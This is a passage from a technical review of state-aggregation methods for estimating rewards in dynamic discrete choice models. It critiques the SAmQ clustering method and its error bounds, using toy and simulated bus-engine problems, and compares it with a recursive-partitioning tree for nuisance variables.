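The true values satisfy this equation, but so do θ₁ = 2 with θ₂ = 0, and θ₁ = 5 with θ₂ = −3. Before merging, the likelihood has a curvature of 0.098 in every direction. Merging leaves this unchanged when both parameters rise together, but reduces it to zero when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. Because C_H is zero, Theorem 1 implies nothing about recovery, though it would imply perfect recovery if C_H were positive.

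An exact tie is not necessary. With θ₂ = 1.1, the Q error of the merged model would be 0.1, and the analyst would still learn only the sum of the parameters.

Grouping states by action value has a weakness: it favors merging states that are equally attractive for different reasons, because the resulting Q error is small. These states are among the most useful observations for estimating a reward, since they show how the agent trades one feature off against another.

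### How many clusters the parameters need

With n_s clusters and n_a actions, there are n_s(n_a − 1) free log odds, and the merged model needs at least one per parameter. Two clusters and two actions give just enough for θ₁ and R. With two actions, a reward with 90 parameters would need at least 90 clusters.

The log odds must also depend on different combinations of the parameters. If an analyst formed a hundred clusters of trips, each with equally many night and airport trips, all their log odds would depend only on θ₁ + θ₂. The two bus clusters identify both parameters because their feature contrasts for θ₁ and R are not proportional. The contrasts are −0.55 and 0.89 in the low cluster, and −2.60 and 0.78 in the high one.

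When there are exactly as many log odds as parameters, a perfect fit is not evidence that the model is right, as in the two-cluster bus model. Andrews and colleagues propose confidence intervals that widen as a model's fit gets worse, but their method needs more equations than parameters.

Adding a cluster does not guarantee that a test will detect the error in practice. With mileages 2 and 3 separated and 0 and 1 still merged, there are three log odds for two parameters, so the fit is no longer perfect. But an ordinary test would need about 30,000 months of data to have an even chance of detecting the error. Comparing choices within a cluster is far more sensitive. With 1,000 months of data, the replacement rates at mileages 0 and 1 would typically differ by six standard errors. However, the rates at mileages 2 and 3 would also differ by more than four standard errors, even though merging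 those two is nearly harmless.

Splitting clusters can restore the contrasts and reduce the bias, but it leaves fewer observations in each cluster. Rust's 8,156 observations average about 91 per bin with his 90 bins, but would average less than one per cluster with 9,000 clusters. Geng and colleagues' algorithm divides by the number of times each action is observed in each cluster, so every action must be observed at least once in every cluster.

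The right balance depends on the length of the record. With 1,000 months of data from the toy bus problem, spread equally over the mileages, using two clusters instead of the full model lowers the standard error of R from about 0.18 to about 0.14 but brings a bias of 0.45. If the analyst knows the transition law, the two-cluster estimates have the lower expected squared error only for records shorter than about 60 months, and these formulas are rough for so little data. Merging is more attractive when the analyst must also estimate the transitions from each of many states.

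### Checking the curvature after clustering

Geng and colleagues concede that choosing clusters to maximise curvature would be very difficult. They recommend minimising the Q error and then checking C_H numerically, but they report no C_H values for their own experiments.

The check starts with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the merged log-likelihood, at the estimated parameters. With its sign reversed, its eigenvalues are the curvatures in a set of perpendicular directions, and its eigenvectors are those directions. For the two-cluster bus model, the matrix is

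| | θ₁ | R |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.624 | −0.228 |
| R | −0.228 | 0.135 |

Its eigenvalues are 0.714 and 0.046. The data are least informative along the eigenvector for 0.046, where R rises by 2.5 for every unit increase in θ₁.

*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) proves that, under mild conditions, parameters are locally identified exactly when the information matrix has no zero eigenvalue. In a correctly specified model, that matrix is the negative of the expected Hessian. If an eigenvalue is zero, more data will not help, because no estimator can converge to the true value of an unidentified parameter (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008, *identification*).

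One of the mild conditions is that the matrix has the same rank at nearby parameter values. Suppose a reward depends on θ only through θ³, and the true θ is zero. The likelihood then has zero curvature at the true value, even though each value of θ predicts different choices. A zero eigenvalue at a single point is therefore a reason to examine the likelihood farther from that point.

How small an eigenvalue can be before it causes trouble depends on the units. Measuring R in cents instead of dollars, for example, would divide the curvature for R by 10,000. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, use the logarithms of positive parameters, so that distances represent proportional errors. Another way to judge an eigenvalue λ is to convert it to an approximate standard error, 1/√(Nλ), for N observations. With λ =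 0.046 and 1,000 months, the standard error is about 0.15 in the least certain direction.

For t parameters, Oğuz and Bray count t fixed-point equations to compute the gradient and another t(t + 1)/2 to compute the full Hessian. With 90 parameters, the Hessian adds 4,095 equations. After merging, each equation is a linear system with only as many unknowns as there are clusters.

The average squared gradient, already used to choose steps in the outer loop, is a good substitute for second derivatives when the model is correct, but a merged model usually isn't correct. Wang and Hao studied a similar shortcut in models fitted by least squares. In a model of HIV infection, leaving out the second derivatives made the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty wrong by more than a factor of ten.

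The Hessian describes the likelihood only near the estimate, while Theorem 1 requires enough curvature all the way from θ̃ to θ*. To examine the likelihood farther from the estimate, the analyst can fix one parameter at a series of values and maximise the likelihood over the others each time. The maximised values form a curve called a likelihood profile. The 95 per cent confidence interval contains every value of the fixed parameter whose total log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Wang and Hao call a parameter practically identifiable if this interval is bounded on both sides.

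With all four bus mileages in one cluster, the profile for R is flat, because the best θ₁ for each R gives exactly the same likelihood. With two clusters and 1,000 months, the interval for R runs from roughly 1.3 to 1.8, which is bounded and looks reasonable but excludes the true value of 2. The curvature check can't detect this error. The smallest curvature is even higher in the two-cluster model than in the full model, where it is 0.029 for the same record.

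Profiles require a new optimisation at every point. *Diagnosing parameter unidentifiability in stochastic dynamics with an application to flocking models* (2026) recommends first checking the Hessian, which can also show whether more data would help. The check tracks the curvature of the total log-likelihood as observations accumulate. Steady growth means that new data are still adding information, while stagnation suggests that the data do not inform some direction in parameter space. However, *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) cautions that curvature is a poor measure of uncertainty when parameters are not identifiable, and favours profiles as a compromise between information and computing time.

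To look for bias, the analyst can re-estimate the model with finer clusters, as Rust did with 175 mileage bins. But an analyst who splits the wrong clusters can miss the bias. In the toy problem, splitting only the high cluster would leave the estimates stable but still biased.

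## Clustering states by estimated action values

Since the Q error limits the error in the reward parameters, a natural way to choose clusters is to merge states with similar action values. Geng and colleagues built a method on this idea and called it SAmQ, short for State Aggregation minimizing Q error. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the action values Q(s, a) from the recorded choices.
2. Group the states into n_s clusters with similar estimated action values.
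3. Estimate θ with the nested fixed-point method, using the clusters as states.

In step 2, the distance between two states is the largest gap between their action values:

d(s, s′) = max over a of | Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a) |

In the toy bus problem, replacing the engine has a value of −2.252 at every mileage, so the distance between two mileages depends only on the value of keeping the engine. The distance is 1.245 between mileages 0 and 1, 1.109 between 1 and 2, and 1.000 between 2 and 3.

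### Action values from deep PQR

Step 1 must estimate the action values, Q, before θ is known. Any method that estimates Q well will work. Geng and colleagues use deep PQR, which is named for its three stages (policy, Q and reward), but SAmQ runs only the first two.

The policy stage estimates the probability of each action in each state. With four mileages, an analyst could simply count. When most states appear in the record once or never, a neural network has to generalise from similar states. Deep PQR trains this network with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2018. AIRL trains a classifier alongside the policy network to distinguish recorded actions from actions that the policy network generates. The classifier's probability that an action is a recorded one has the form

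D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π̂(a | s))

where π̂ is the current policy and f is another network.

Suppose π̂ replaces 20 per cent of engines at mileage 1, while the real agent replaces 42 per cent. With equal numbers of recorded and generated actions, the best classifier assigns D = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.20) = 0.68 to replacing the engine and D = 0.42 to keeping it. The policy network's training reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is 0.74 for replacing and −0.32 for keeping, so the network learns to replace more often. When π̂ reaches 42 per cent, D is one half for both actions and f equals log π. AIRL can also recover a reward, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the reward does not depend on the action. Deep PQR uses only the policy from AIRL.

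Since choice probabilities do not reveal the level of the action values, the fitted-Q stage solves the anchor equation from the section on identification, using only the observations in which the agent took the anchor action A. For each of these it computes a target

y = g(s) + γ [ h(s′) − log π̂(A | s′) ]

where g(s) is the anchor's known reward and h is the current guess for its action value. A network learns to predict y from s, its predictions become the new h, and the process repeats. In the toy problem, with replacement as the anchor and a first guess of zero, h is −1.126 after one round, −1.689 after two and −1.970 after three, and it converges to −2.252. The log odds then give the values of the other actions, as before.

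When the anchor action is rare, this stage has little data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) compared deep PQR with an alternative that learns from the transitions after every action, using 2,500 simulated trajectories for both. As the number of available actions rose from 5 to 40, the anchor observations fell from about 6,400 to 800. Deep PQR's mean squared error in the reward rose above 4, while the alternative's stayed below 0.5. These errors were measured in the reward, but they came from the stage that SAmQ relies on.

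The same difficulty could arise with real buses, where replacement is the natural anchor. Rust's 1975 buses averaged about 257,000 miles before a replacement. At roughly 3,300 miles a month, a replacement would occur in no more than about one month in 80.

### What a wrong anchor does to the clusters

In the bus problem, the analyst can't know the anchor's reward in advance, because the replacement cost R is one of the parameters to estimate. But clustering requires less information than recovering the reward does. In the toy problem, setting the reward for replacement to zero raises every action value by 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so the distances between states stay the same.

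Assuming the wrong scale for the shocks is also harmless when the anchor's reward is zero. The deep PQR paper shows that changing the assumed scale then multiplies every action value by the same factor. All the distances change in the same proportion, so the best clusters stay the same.

An error in the anchor's reward is more serious if it varies between states. If the analyst assumes that keeping an engine earns zero at every mileage, the estimated distance between mileages 0 and 1 becomes 1.75 instead of 1.245, and the distance between 1 and 2 becomes 1.5 instead of 1.109. The best two clusters stay the same here but could change in other problems.

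In general, a wrong anchor shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount, and that amount can vary between states. The shift doesn't change the differences between actions, so it can't make two states look identical if the agent behaves differently in them. But it can hide a difference in the states' overall values. The analyst might then merge the two depots from an earlier section, where the agent behaves identically but one charges rent on arrival.

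### Why SAmQ discards the action values

The method estimates action values for every state, uses them to group the states, and then discards them. If the estimates were exact, step 3 would be unnecessary, because subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q would give the reward directly. Deep PQR's third stage computes the reward this way.

The reward is often a small difference between two large numbers. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 in every period adds up to an action value of 100, so a 1 per cent error in Q is as large as the reward.

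Clustering states tolerates errors in the estimates of Q better than computing rewards directly from them does. An error that is the same in every state cancels out of the distances, and small errors matter mainly for states near the boundary between two clusters. Step 3 then uses the recorded choices to estimate only the few parameters in the reward formula. This takes much less data than training a neural network, but the analyst has to trust the formula. SAmQ makes most sense when the estimates of Q are good enough to group states but too noisy to compute rewards from, and when economic knowledge suggests a credible formula.

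Geng and colleagues also argue that Q is easier to estimate than the reward, citing the error bounds for deep PQR. When the agent is patient, an error in the estimated policy adds about twice as much to the bound for the reward as to the bound for Q. These bounds are upper limits, so the actual errors may not differ in the same way.

### K-means and the Q error

For step 2, Geng and colleagues use K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with n_s centres, assigns each observation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its observations, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. They write that clustering states with similar action values minimises the Q error, which is the largest distance to a representative state, but K-means instead reduces the sum of the squared distances to the centres.

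The two objectives can favour different clusters even when the action values are exact. The table shows the three ways to divide the toy bus's mileages into two contiguous ranges, assuming an infinite record with equally many months at each mileage. The sum of squares counts each mileage once.

| Clusters | Sum of squares | Q error | Estimated θ₁ | Estimated R | Squared error | Average log-likelihood |
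|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 1.275 | 1.245 | 0.92 | 1.55 | 0.204 | −0.572 |
| {0} and {1, 2, 3} | 2.226 | 1.109 | 1.10 | 2.22 | 0.059 | −0.598 |
| {0, 1, 2} and {3} | 2.774 | 1.245 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.455 | −0.614 |

K-means groups the mileages into {0, 1} and {2, 3}. The clustering with the smallest Q error is {0} and {1, 2, 3}, with mileage 2 representing the larger cluster. The squared error of its estimates is less than a third of that from the k-means clustering.

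The improvement comes from giving new engines their own cluster. At the true parameters, this brings the merged model's value for a bus with a new engine much closer to the truth (−0.75 instead of −1.07). The remaining error has the opposite effect on R. After a month, a new engine that the agent keeps is at mileage 1, but the merged model treats it as an average of mileages 1, 2 and 3. This makes keeping a new engine look worse than it is, so a higher R is needed to fit the agent's usual choice to keep it.

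A smaller Q error does not always give better estimates. Grouping the states into {0, 1} and {2, 3} gives the same Q error as grouping them into {0, 1, 2} and {3}, but less than half the squared error. With three clusters, K-means and minimizing the Q error both give {0}, {1} and {2, 3}, the nearly harmless merge from the previous section.

Unlike the Q error, K-means also depends on how often each state appears in the data. In a long record of the toy bus, new engines are more common than old ones, and with those frequencies K-means would split the states into {0} and {1, 2, 3} by a narrow margin.

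The gap between the two objectives can be much larger when some states are rare. Suppose an action is worth 0 in one state, 1 in another and 5 in a third, and the data contain 1,000 months in each of the first two states and one in the third. With two clusters, K-means merges the states worth 1 and 5, which gives a Q error of 4. Merging the states worth 0 and 1 would reduce the Q error to 1 but raise the sum of squares from 16 to 500. The K-means clusters may still be better for estimation, depending on how much the rare state affects decisions elsewhere. But the theory behind SAmQ concerns the largest distance, so it gives no reason to expect this.

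### The finite-sample bound

Theorem 2 of Geng and colleagues limits the total error of SAmQ with N observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimate and θ* is at most B + V. B limits the bias:

B = 4/(C_H (1 − γ)) × [ (R_max + 1)/(1 − γ) × 4/(n_s^(1/n_a) − 1) + 2e_Q + e_c ]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value, n_a is the number of actions, e_Q is the error in the estimated action values, and e_c is the shortfall of the clustering algorithm. The factor in front comes from Theorem 1, and the expression in square brackets is a bound on the Q error of the clusters that SAmQ finds.

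The term with n_s bounds the Q error of the best possible clusters. Each state corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its n_a action values, and all the points lie in a ball of radius ρ = (R_max + 1)/(1 − γ). A known result in geometry shows that (4ρ/r + 1)^n_a small balls of radius r can cover this ball. States in the same small ball form a cluster, so setting the number of small balls equal to n_s and solving for r gives r = 4ρ/(n_s^(1/n_a) − 1).

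The number of clusters needed for a given r thus grows exponentially with the number of actions. In the toy problem, ρ is (3 + 1)/0.5 = 8, so guaranteeing r = 1 would take 33² = 1,089 clusters, even though the problem has only four states. With five actions, it would take 33⁵, or about 39 million. These counts assume the worst case, in which action values could lie anywhere in the ball. In the toy problem, they all lie on a line because the value of replacing never changes, and many real problems probably have similar structure.

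The "+ 1" in ρ is too small when there are many actions. It is meant to cover the shocks, but Kang notes that the log-sum-exp can exceed the largest action value by as much as log n_a. This bound is 0.69 for two actions and 4.6 for a hundred, so log n_a would be safer.

The error e_Q counts twice because the distance between two states depends on two estimated values, and both may be wrong. Geng and colleagues assume a limit on the largest error over all states and actions. They cite earlier work, including the deep PQR paper, for proof that such conditions hold. But that paper's theorem limits only the average error over the data, so an error of 5 in a state that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data would add only 0.005 to the average.

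The shortfall e_c is the clustering algorithm's Q error minus the smallest possible Q error. For K-means, it is 1.245 − 1.109 = 0.136 in the toy problem and 3 in the example with the rare state.

V limits the error from having a finite record:

V = 4(R_max + 1)/(C_H (1 − γ)) × √(log(4|Θ|/δ)/2N) + 4(R_max + 1)/(C_H (1 − γ)²) × √(log(8 n_s n_a |Θ|/δ)/2N) / (C_uni − √(log(4 n_s n_a |Θ|/δ)/2N))

The first term reflects chance variation in the likelihood and does not depend on the number of clusters. |Θ| is the number of candidate values of θ, so the theorem assumes the analyst searches over a finite list. The second term comes from estimating the average reward and transitions of each cluster. C_uni is a lower bound on the share of observations in each cluster-action pair. Merging mileages 2 and 3 in the toy bus problem reduces the variance by raising the smallest share from 1 to 7 per cent.

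### How much data the bound requires

There are n_s · n_a combinations and their shares add up to one, so C_uni can be at most 1/(n_s · n_a). The theorem applies only if C_uni is larger than the square root subtracted from it. Even in the best case, N must therefore exceed

(n_s · n_a)² × log(4 n_s n_a |Θ|/δ) / 2

With two actions, 95 per cent confidence and a single candidate for θ, this comes to about 1,500 observations for 10 clusters, 194,000 for 100 clusters and 24 million for 1,000 clusters. In their experiments on sample size, Geng and colleagues obtained accurate estimates with 100 clusters and at most 10,000 observations, so the requirement is far stricter than necessary in practice.

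The published bound also omits the square in Theorem 1, as noted in the previous section, and the proof omits it again for the sampling error. With the square restored, the guaranteed distance is √B + √V. V shrinks like 1/√N, so √V shrinks only like N^(−1/4). Reducing this part of the guaranteed error to a tenth would therefore take 10,000 times as much data, rather than the 100 times implied by the published version. Maximum likelihood estimates normally improve at the faster 1/√N rate, so the slow rate is a weakness of the proof and probably has little to do with SAmQ itself.

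SAmQ also uses the same observations to form the clusters and to estimate θ, although the proof treats the clusters as fixed in advance. An analyst could avoid this problem by clustering on one half of the record and estimating on the other. This split would not remove the gap between averages over states and averages over actions, described in an earlier section.

### Choosing the number of clusters

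The bound is too loose to find the number of clusters that best balances bias against variance, so the analyst has to choose that number another way.

To choose the number of clusters, Geng and colleagues suggest the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), or using fewer clusters when computing time is limited. Both criteria equal −2 times the total log-likelihood plus a penalty for each parameter, which is 2 for AIC and log N for BIC. The analyst picks the model with the lowest score.

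It is unclear which parameters the penalty should count. θ has the same number of components however many clusters there are, so if the analyst counts only those, the penalty never changes and the criterion selects the best fit. More clusters do mean more transition probabilities, but the partial likelihood leaves out the transition terms. Adding them would not solve the problem, because the likelihoods for different clusterings would then describe different events and would not be comparable. For example, predicting which of two clusters comes next is easier than predicting which of a hundred does.

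A good fit to the choices is also an unreliable guide to the reward. In the table above, the clustering {0, 1} and {2, 3} fits better than {0} and {1, 2, 3} by 0.026 log units per month, or 26 over 1,000 months. Both have two clusters and two reward parameters, so AIC and BIC would strongly favour the first, even though its squared error is more than three times as large.

### Simulated buses

Geng and colleagues tested SAmQ on a simulated bus company that can replace an engine or give it regular service. The state describes how much the engine has been used since the last replacement, for example in miles and time. They solved the problem for known reward parameters, simulated choices from the solution, and compared each method's estimates with the true values. The paper doesn't state the parameter values or the sample size for the main comparison, but the settings are in the code, which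 Geng released as *State Aggregation Minimizing Q error*.

The main baseline was the usual practice of binning states by their own values, which puts engines with similar use in the same bin. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward parameters, with the paper's margins after the ±.

| Number of clusters | SAmQ | Binning by state value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.046 ± 0.045 | 5.254 ± 2.860 |
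| 10 | 0.014 ± 0.013 | 1.569 ± 1.218 |
| 50 | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.012 ± 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.001 ± 0.000 | 0.003 ± 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.008 ± 0.002 |

With 5 or 10 clusters, SAmQ's error is less than a hundredth of the error from binning. With 100 clusters, the difference is within the margins of error, so an analyst who can use that many clusters may gain little from SAmQ on a similar problem. Both methods do worse with 1,000 clusters than with 100, as expected when each cluster has too little data.

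The nested method without any merging had an error of 0.199, about 50 times the error of SAmQ with 1,000 clusters. This is surprising because the unmerged model is the correct one. The error is probably large because the algorithm estimates transitions separately for each state, from very few observations. Rust avoided this problem by assuming that the monthly increase in mileage follows the same distribution at every mileage, which left only a few transition probabilities to estimate. Geng and colleagues don't say whether their unmerged version did anything similar. If it didn't, a better model of the transitions would also provide part of the apparent gain from merging.

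Deep PQR on its own had an error of 1.276. Applying all three of its stages to merged states reduced the error to between 0.33 and 0.39 in nine of ten cases, whether the clusters came from SAmQ or from binning. In the tenth case, which used five SAmQ clusters, the error was 1.557. Geng and colleagues attribute deep PQR's poor results to the amount of data that neural networks require. The comparison also favours SAmQ because SAmQ assumes a formula for the reward, while deep PQR works without one. Geng and colleagues did not test what happens when the formula is wrong.

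The bus problem is an easy test for step 1. In Rust's model, replacement has the same action value at every mileage, so the distance between two states is the difference between their log odds of replacement, which the policy stage already provides. If the simulation shares this feature, an analyst could obtain the same clusters without the fitted-Q stage, so the results are almost no evidence of how well that stage works.

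### An irrelevant variable

In a separate simulation, Geng and colleagues added a variable, spread evenly between −5 and 5, that affected neither the reward nor the transitions of the real state. Plots of the clusters showed that SAmQ grouped states only by the real variable, whereas binning also split them by the irrelevant one.

Action values are useful for clustering because states that differ only in an irrelevant variable have the same action values, so the distance between them is zero. Binning doesn't distinguish relevant variables from irrelevant ones. With ten bins per variable, adding three irrelevant variables would turn 10 bins into 10,000, each with about a thousandth as much data as before.

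But a variable with no effect is an ideal case, like the colour of the buses in an earlier section. Geng and colleagues report no parameter errors for this example and did not test a variable with a weak effect. Real data probably contain many weak effects, and an analyst would want to know how weak one must be to be safely ignored.

### Noise in the action values

Geng and colleagues tested how much SAmQ depends on step 1 by adding Gaussian noise to the estimated action values before clustering. They measured the noise as the ratio of its variance to the variance of Q.

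| Number of clusters | Error with noise share 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0042 |
| 50 | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 | 0.0083 |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 0.0111 | 0.0025 | 0.0211 | 0.0261 |

With the most noise, the errors are five to eight times as large as with almost none, but still small compared with the error of 1.569 from binning with 10 clusters. With 100 clusters, however, the noisiest version of SAmQ does slightly worse than binning did in the main comparison (0.0042 against 0.003).

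Geng and colleagues attribute the robustness to step 3, which estimates θ again from the recorded choices. This fits the argument for discarding Q, but random noise is a mild kind of error that moves individual states into the wrong cluster more or less haphazardly. The experiment does not cover errors that shift many neighbouring states together, as a wrong anchor or a network that has not learned some region of the state space would.

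### Why more data did not always help

Another experiment varied the number of observations.

| Number of clusters | Error with 1,000 observations | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| 50 | 0.0031 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 0.0274 | 0.0115 | 0.0139 | 0.0035 | 0.0051 |

More clusters gave smaller errors at every sample size, but more data did not always reduce them. With 50 clusters, for example, the error was twice as large with 10,000 observations as with 2,500. Geng and colleagues explain that a larger sample contains more distinct states, so K-means has to merge more of them to reach the same number of clusters.

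This explanation is only partly convincing. A larger sample will include more unusual states, which can widen the clusters. But the bias depends mainly on the clusters' width, which should level off as the sample grows. After that, more data should reduce the sampling error without adding much bias.

Chance may explain much of the pattern. Geng and colleagues give no margins for this experiment, but in the main comparison, the margins for 5 and 10 clusters were about as large as the errors. Either way, once merging causes most of the error, collecting more data with the same number of clusters achieves little, and the analyst should use the extra data to support more clusters.

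### Airline entry

The only test on real data used airlines' decisions about which routes to enter, a dataset that the deep PQR paper had also used. The state included features of the two cities, the airline and its competitors on the route. Nobody knows the airlines' true rewards, so Geng and colleagues compared how well the estimated models predicted decisions in held-out data. SAmQ predicted better than binning for most of the airlines.

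Better prediction is useful evidence that the clusters capture what matters for the airlines' choices. It is much weaker evidence that the estimated rewards are accurate, since the toy bus example shows that clusters that fit better can give worse reward estimates.

In the deep PQR paper, Geng and colleagues used rewards estimated from the same data to predict how airlines' entry decisions would change as the number of non-stop competitors on each route rose from five to nine. Most airlines became less likely to enter, as expected, but American Airlines became more likely to. The paper suggests that unobserved factors distorted the estimated effect of competition. For instance, high demand on a route may attract both American and its rivals. An estimated reward with this flaw could still predict well on held-out data, because the same unobserved factors affect that data too.

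### Larger problems

The experiments provide little evidence about the large problems that motivate merging states. Geng and colleagues report no running times, although saving computation is one of SAmQ's main purposes. Step 3 is faster with fewer states, but step 1 trains neural networks on the full state space, and a fair comparison would have to include that training time.

The simulated bus also has only two actions. With more actions, states have more ways to differ, so the same number of clusters may fit them less well. Anchor observations may also become scarcer, and this scarcity made deep PQR much less accurate in the tests with up to 40 actions. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) says it is unclear whether methods that approximate or partition the state space are generally applicable when there are many states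 and actions.

Geng and colleagues compared SAmQ's clustering only with binning by state value, which ignores the agent's behaviour. They did not compare it with other data-driven methods, such as the decision trees of Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan, or with an algorithm that minimises the largest distance directly. The results therefore show that using behaviour to form clusters helps, but not whether estimated action values are the best summary of behaviour for this purpose.

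## Other ways of choosing the clusters

SAmQ has to estimate action values before it can form clusters, and that estimation requires a neural network and an anchor action. An analyst can avoid both by comparing states on the actions the agent takes in the record and where those actions lead. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan do this with a decision tree. Economists who study shopping often use theory to decide which states to treat as the same.

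### Variables of interest and nuisance variables

Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan revised their method in *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models in High-Dimensional Settings*. They divide the state into two parts. One part, x, holds the few variables that the analyst has a theory about, such as mileage in the bus problem. The other, q, holds nuisance variables, which might affect the agent's rewards or the transitions in ways the analyst can't specify.

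One example is a customer deciding whether to renew a cloud storage subscription. Prices and product features go into x. Inflation, reviews and detailed records of how the customer uses the service go into q. The analyst isn't interested in the effect of reviews, but leaving them out could bias the estimated effect of price.

The method merges only values of q. A bus problem with 20 mileage values and ten nuisance variables that each take ten values has 200 billion states. If four clusters of q capture everything relevant, 80 states remain. The method leaves mileage, the variable the analyst cares about most, unchanged. But it also can't reduce the number of values of x when there are too many.

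### The definition of a perfect discretisation

In a perfect discretisation, two values of q can share a cluster only if three things are true at every x:

1. The agent chooses each action with the same probability at both.
2. Each action leads from both to every possible next state with the same probability.
3. Every earlier state and action leads to both with the same probability.

If two states meet the conditions on both choices and where actions lead, their rewards can differ only by an amount that is the same for every action. The log odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference between their rewards plus the discounted difference between the values of what follows them. When two states have the same log odds and their actions lead to the same places, the difference between the rewards must also be the same.

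The condition on arrivals deals with that amount. In the earlier example of two depots, one of which charges rent on arrival, an agent that sets off for the first depot always reaches it, so the condition keeps the depots in separate clusters. If a coin toss decided which depot the agent reached, the condition would allow them to be merged. The merge would not affect predictions of behaviour, because the agent could do nothing to avoid the rent, and no record of its choices could show which depot charged it.

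In another respect the definition is too strict. A red bus is still red next month, so red and blue buses never lead to the same next state, and the definition puts them in separate clusters even if colour affects nothing. Bisimulation would allow them to share a cluster, because it requires only that they have equal probabilities of moving to each cluster.

### Scoring clusters by counting

One could compare two sets of clusters by estimating θ with each and keeping the set with the higher likelihood, but a tree would then need a full run of the nested fixed-point method for every possible cut it considers. With ten nuisance variables that each take ten values, it has to consider about 500 cuts to reach four clusters.

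Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan instead score clusters with frequencies from the record. Their objective is

F(Π) = F_choice(Π) + λ F_trans(Π)

F_choice = Σ N(x, c, a) log [ N(x, c, a) / N(x, c) ]

F_trans = Σ N(x, c, a, x′, c′) log [ N(x, c, a, x′, c′) / ( N(x, c, a) N(x′, c′) ) ]

N counts the observations that match its arguments. For example, N(x, c, a) is the number of months in which the agent took action a at mileage x in cluster c. The sums run over all combinations that occur in the record. They don't involve θ or the discount factor, so the analyst doesn't have to solve a planning problem until the clusters are final. The analyst can then use any estimator, with x and the cluster as the state.

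F_choice is the log-likelihood of the recorded choices when each cluster has its own choice frequencies. Suppose that, at some mileage, the agent replaces 20 per cent of engines on flat routes and 40 per cent on hilly ones, and that half the buses run on each type of route. Merging the routes gives a replacement rate of 30 per cent and an average log-likelihood of −0.611. Separating them raises the average log-likelihood to −0.587, a gain of 0.024 per month.

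F_trans does the same for transitions, except that it also divides by the number of months in the destination cluster. Without this division, large clusters would score well because they are easy to predict, which is also why transition likelihoods were hard to compare in the previous section. Suppose a cut divides a cluster into equal halves but doesn't help predict where a bus goes next. The chance of landing in the right half is half as large, but so is the number of months there, so the ratio stays the same and the score doesn't improve.

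Colour is different because it persists. After a split between equal numbers of red and blue buses, the destination cluster has half as many months, but a red bus is still certain to land among the red ones. The ratio doubles, so F_trans rises by log 2, or 0.69, for every recorded transition. This gain is larger than the one from separating flat and hilly routes whenever λ is above about 0.035. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan describe the tree as robust to irrelevant variables, but the irrelevant variables in their simulations took new random values each period, whereas many real ones, such as a bus's colour or a customer's home town, hardly change. Splitting on them would not bias the estimates, but it would use up clusters and leave less data in each.

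### Greedy cuts

The tree starts with all values of q in one cluster. It tries every way of cutting a cluster in two along a single variable, keeps the cut that raises F most, and repeats. The running time grows only linearly with the number of nuisance variables. Rescaling a variable doesn't change the result, because only the order of its values matters.

With finite data, almost any cut raises F a little by chance, so the analyst needs a rule for stopping. The options are a minimum number of observations per cluster, a minimum gain per cut and a maximum number of clusters. The analyst chooses values for these settings by scoring the resulting clusters on held-out data. If an event occurs in the held-out data but never in the training data, its estimated probability is zero and the score is minus infinity, so Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan add a tiny number to every count.

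A tree built one cut at a time can miss patterns that involve two variables. Suppose the agent replaces 30 per cent of engines in old buses on hilly routes and in new buses on flat ones, and 10 per cent in the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, cutting by either age or route leaves a 20 per cent replacement rate on both sides. Neither cut improves F_choice, so the tree may stop growing before it captures the pattern. K-means on accurate action values would avoid this problem because it compares only the states' action values.

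In *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models in High-Dimensional Settings*, Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan prove that their algorithm stops only at a perfect discretisation, but the proof assumes that no such pattern exists. They acknowledge that the method does not guarantee consistency, so the clusters may not approach the right ones however much data there is. They also point out that if a nuisance variable has a smooth effect, no finite set of clusters is perfect and some bias is likely.

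### Simulated buses with ten nuisance variables

To test the method, Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan simulated 400 buses over 100 periods. Each bus had ten nuisance variables, each with ten possible values, but only two of the variables mattered. The buses fell into four groups according to whether each of these two variables was below 5. The groups could differ in replacement cost, in how fast mileage rose, in both or in neither. A bus could stay in its group, move at random, or have an even chance each period of moving to the next group in a fixed order. They ran each of the 12 resulting scenarios 100 times.

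In the hardest scenario, the groups differed in both respects and buses never changed group. The true replacement costs were 7, 6, 5 and 4, and the average estimates with four clusters were 6.81, 5.85, 4.84 and 4.44. A model that ignored the nuisance variables gave a single cost of 5.41. In the other 11 scenarios, every group's average estimate was within 0.09 of the true cost.

The nuisance variables also affect the estimated cost of mileage, whose true value was 0.2 per unit in every scenario. The table gives Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan's average estimates for different limits on the number of clusters. Using one cluster means ignoring the nuisance variables.

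| What differs between groups | How buses change group | 1 cluster | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 6 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost and mileage | Never | 0.135 | 0.173 | 0.194 | 0.193 |
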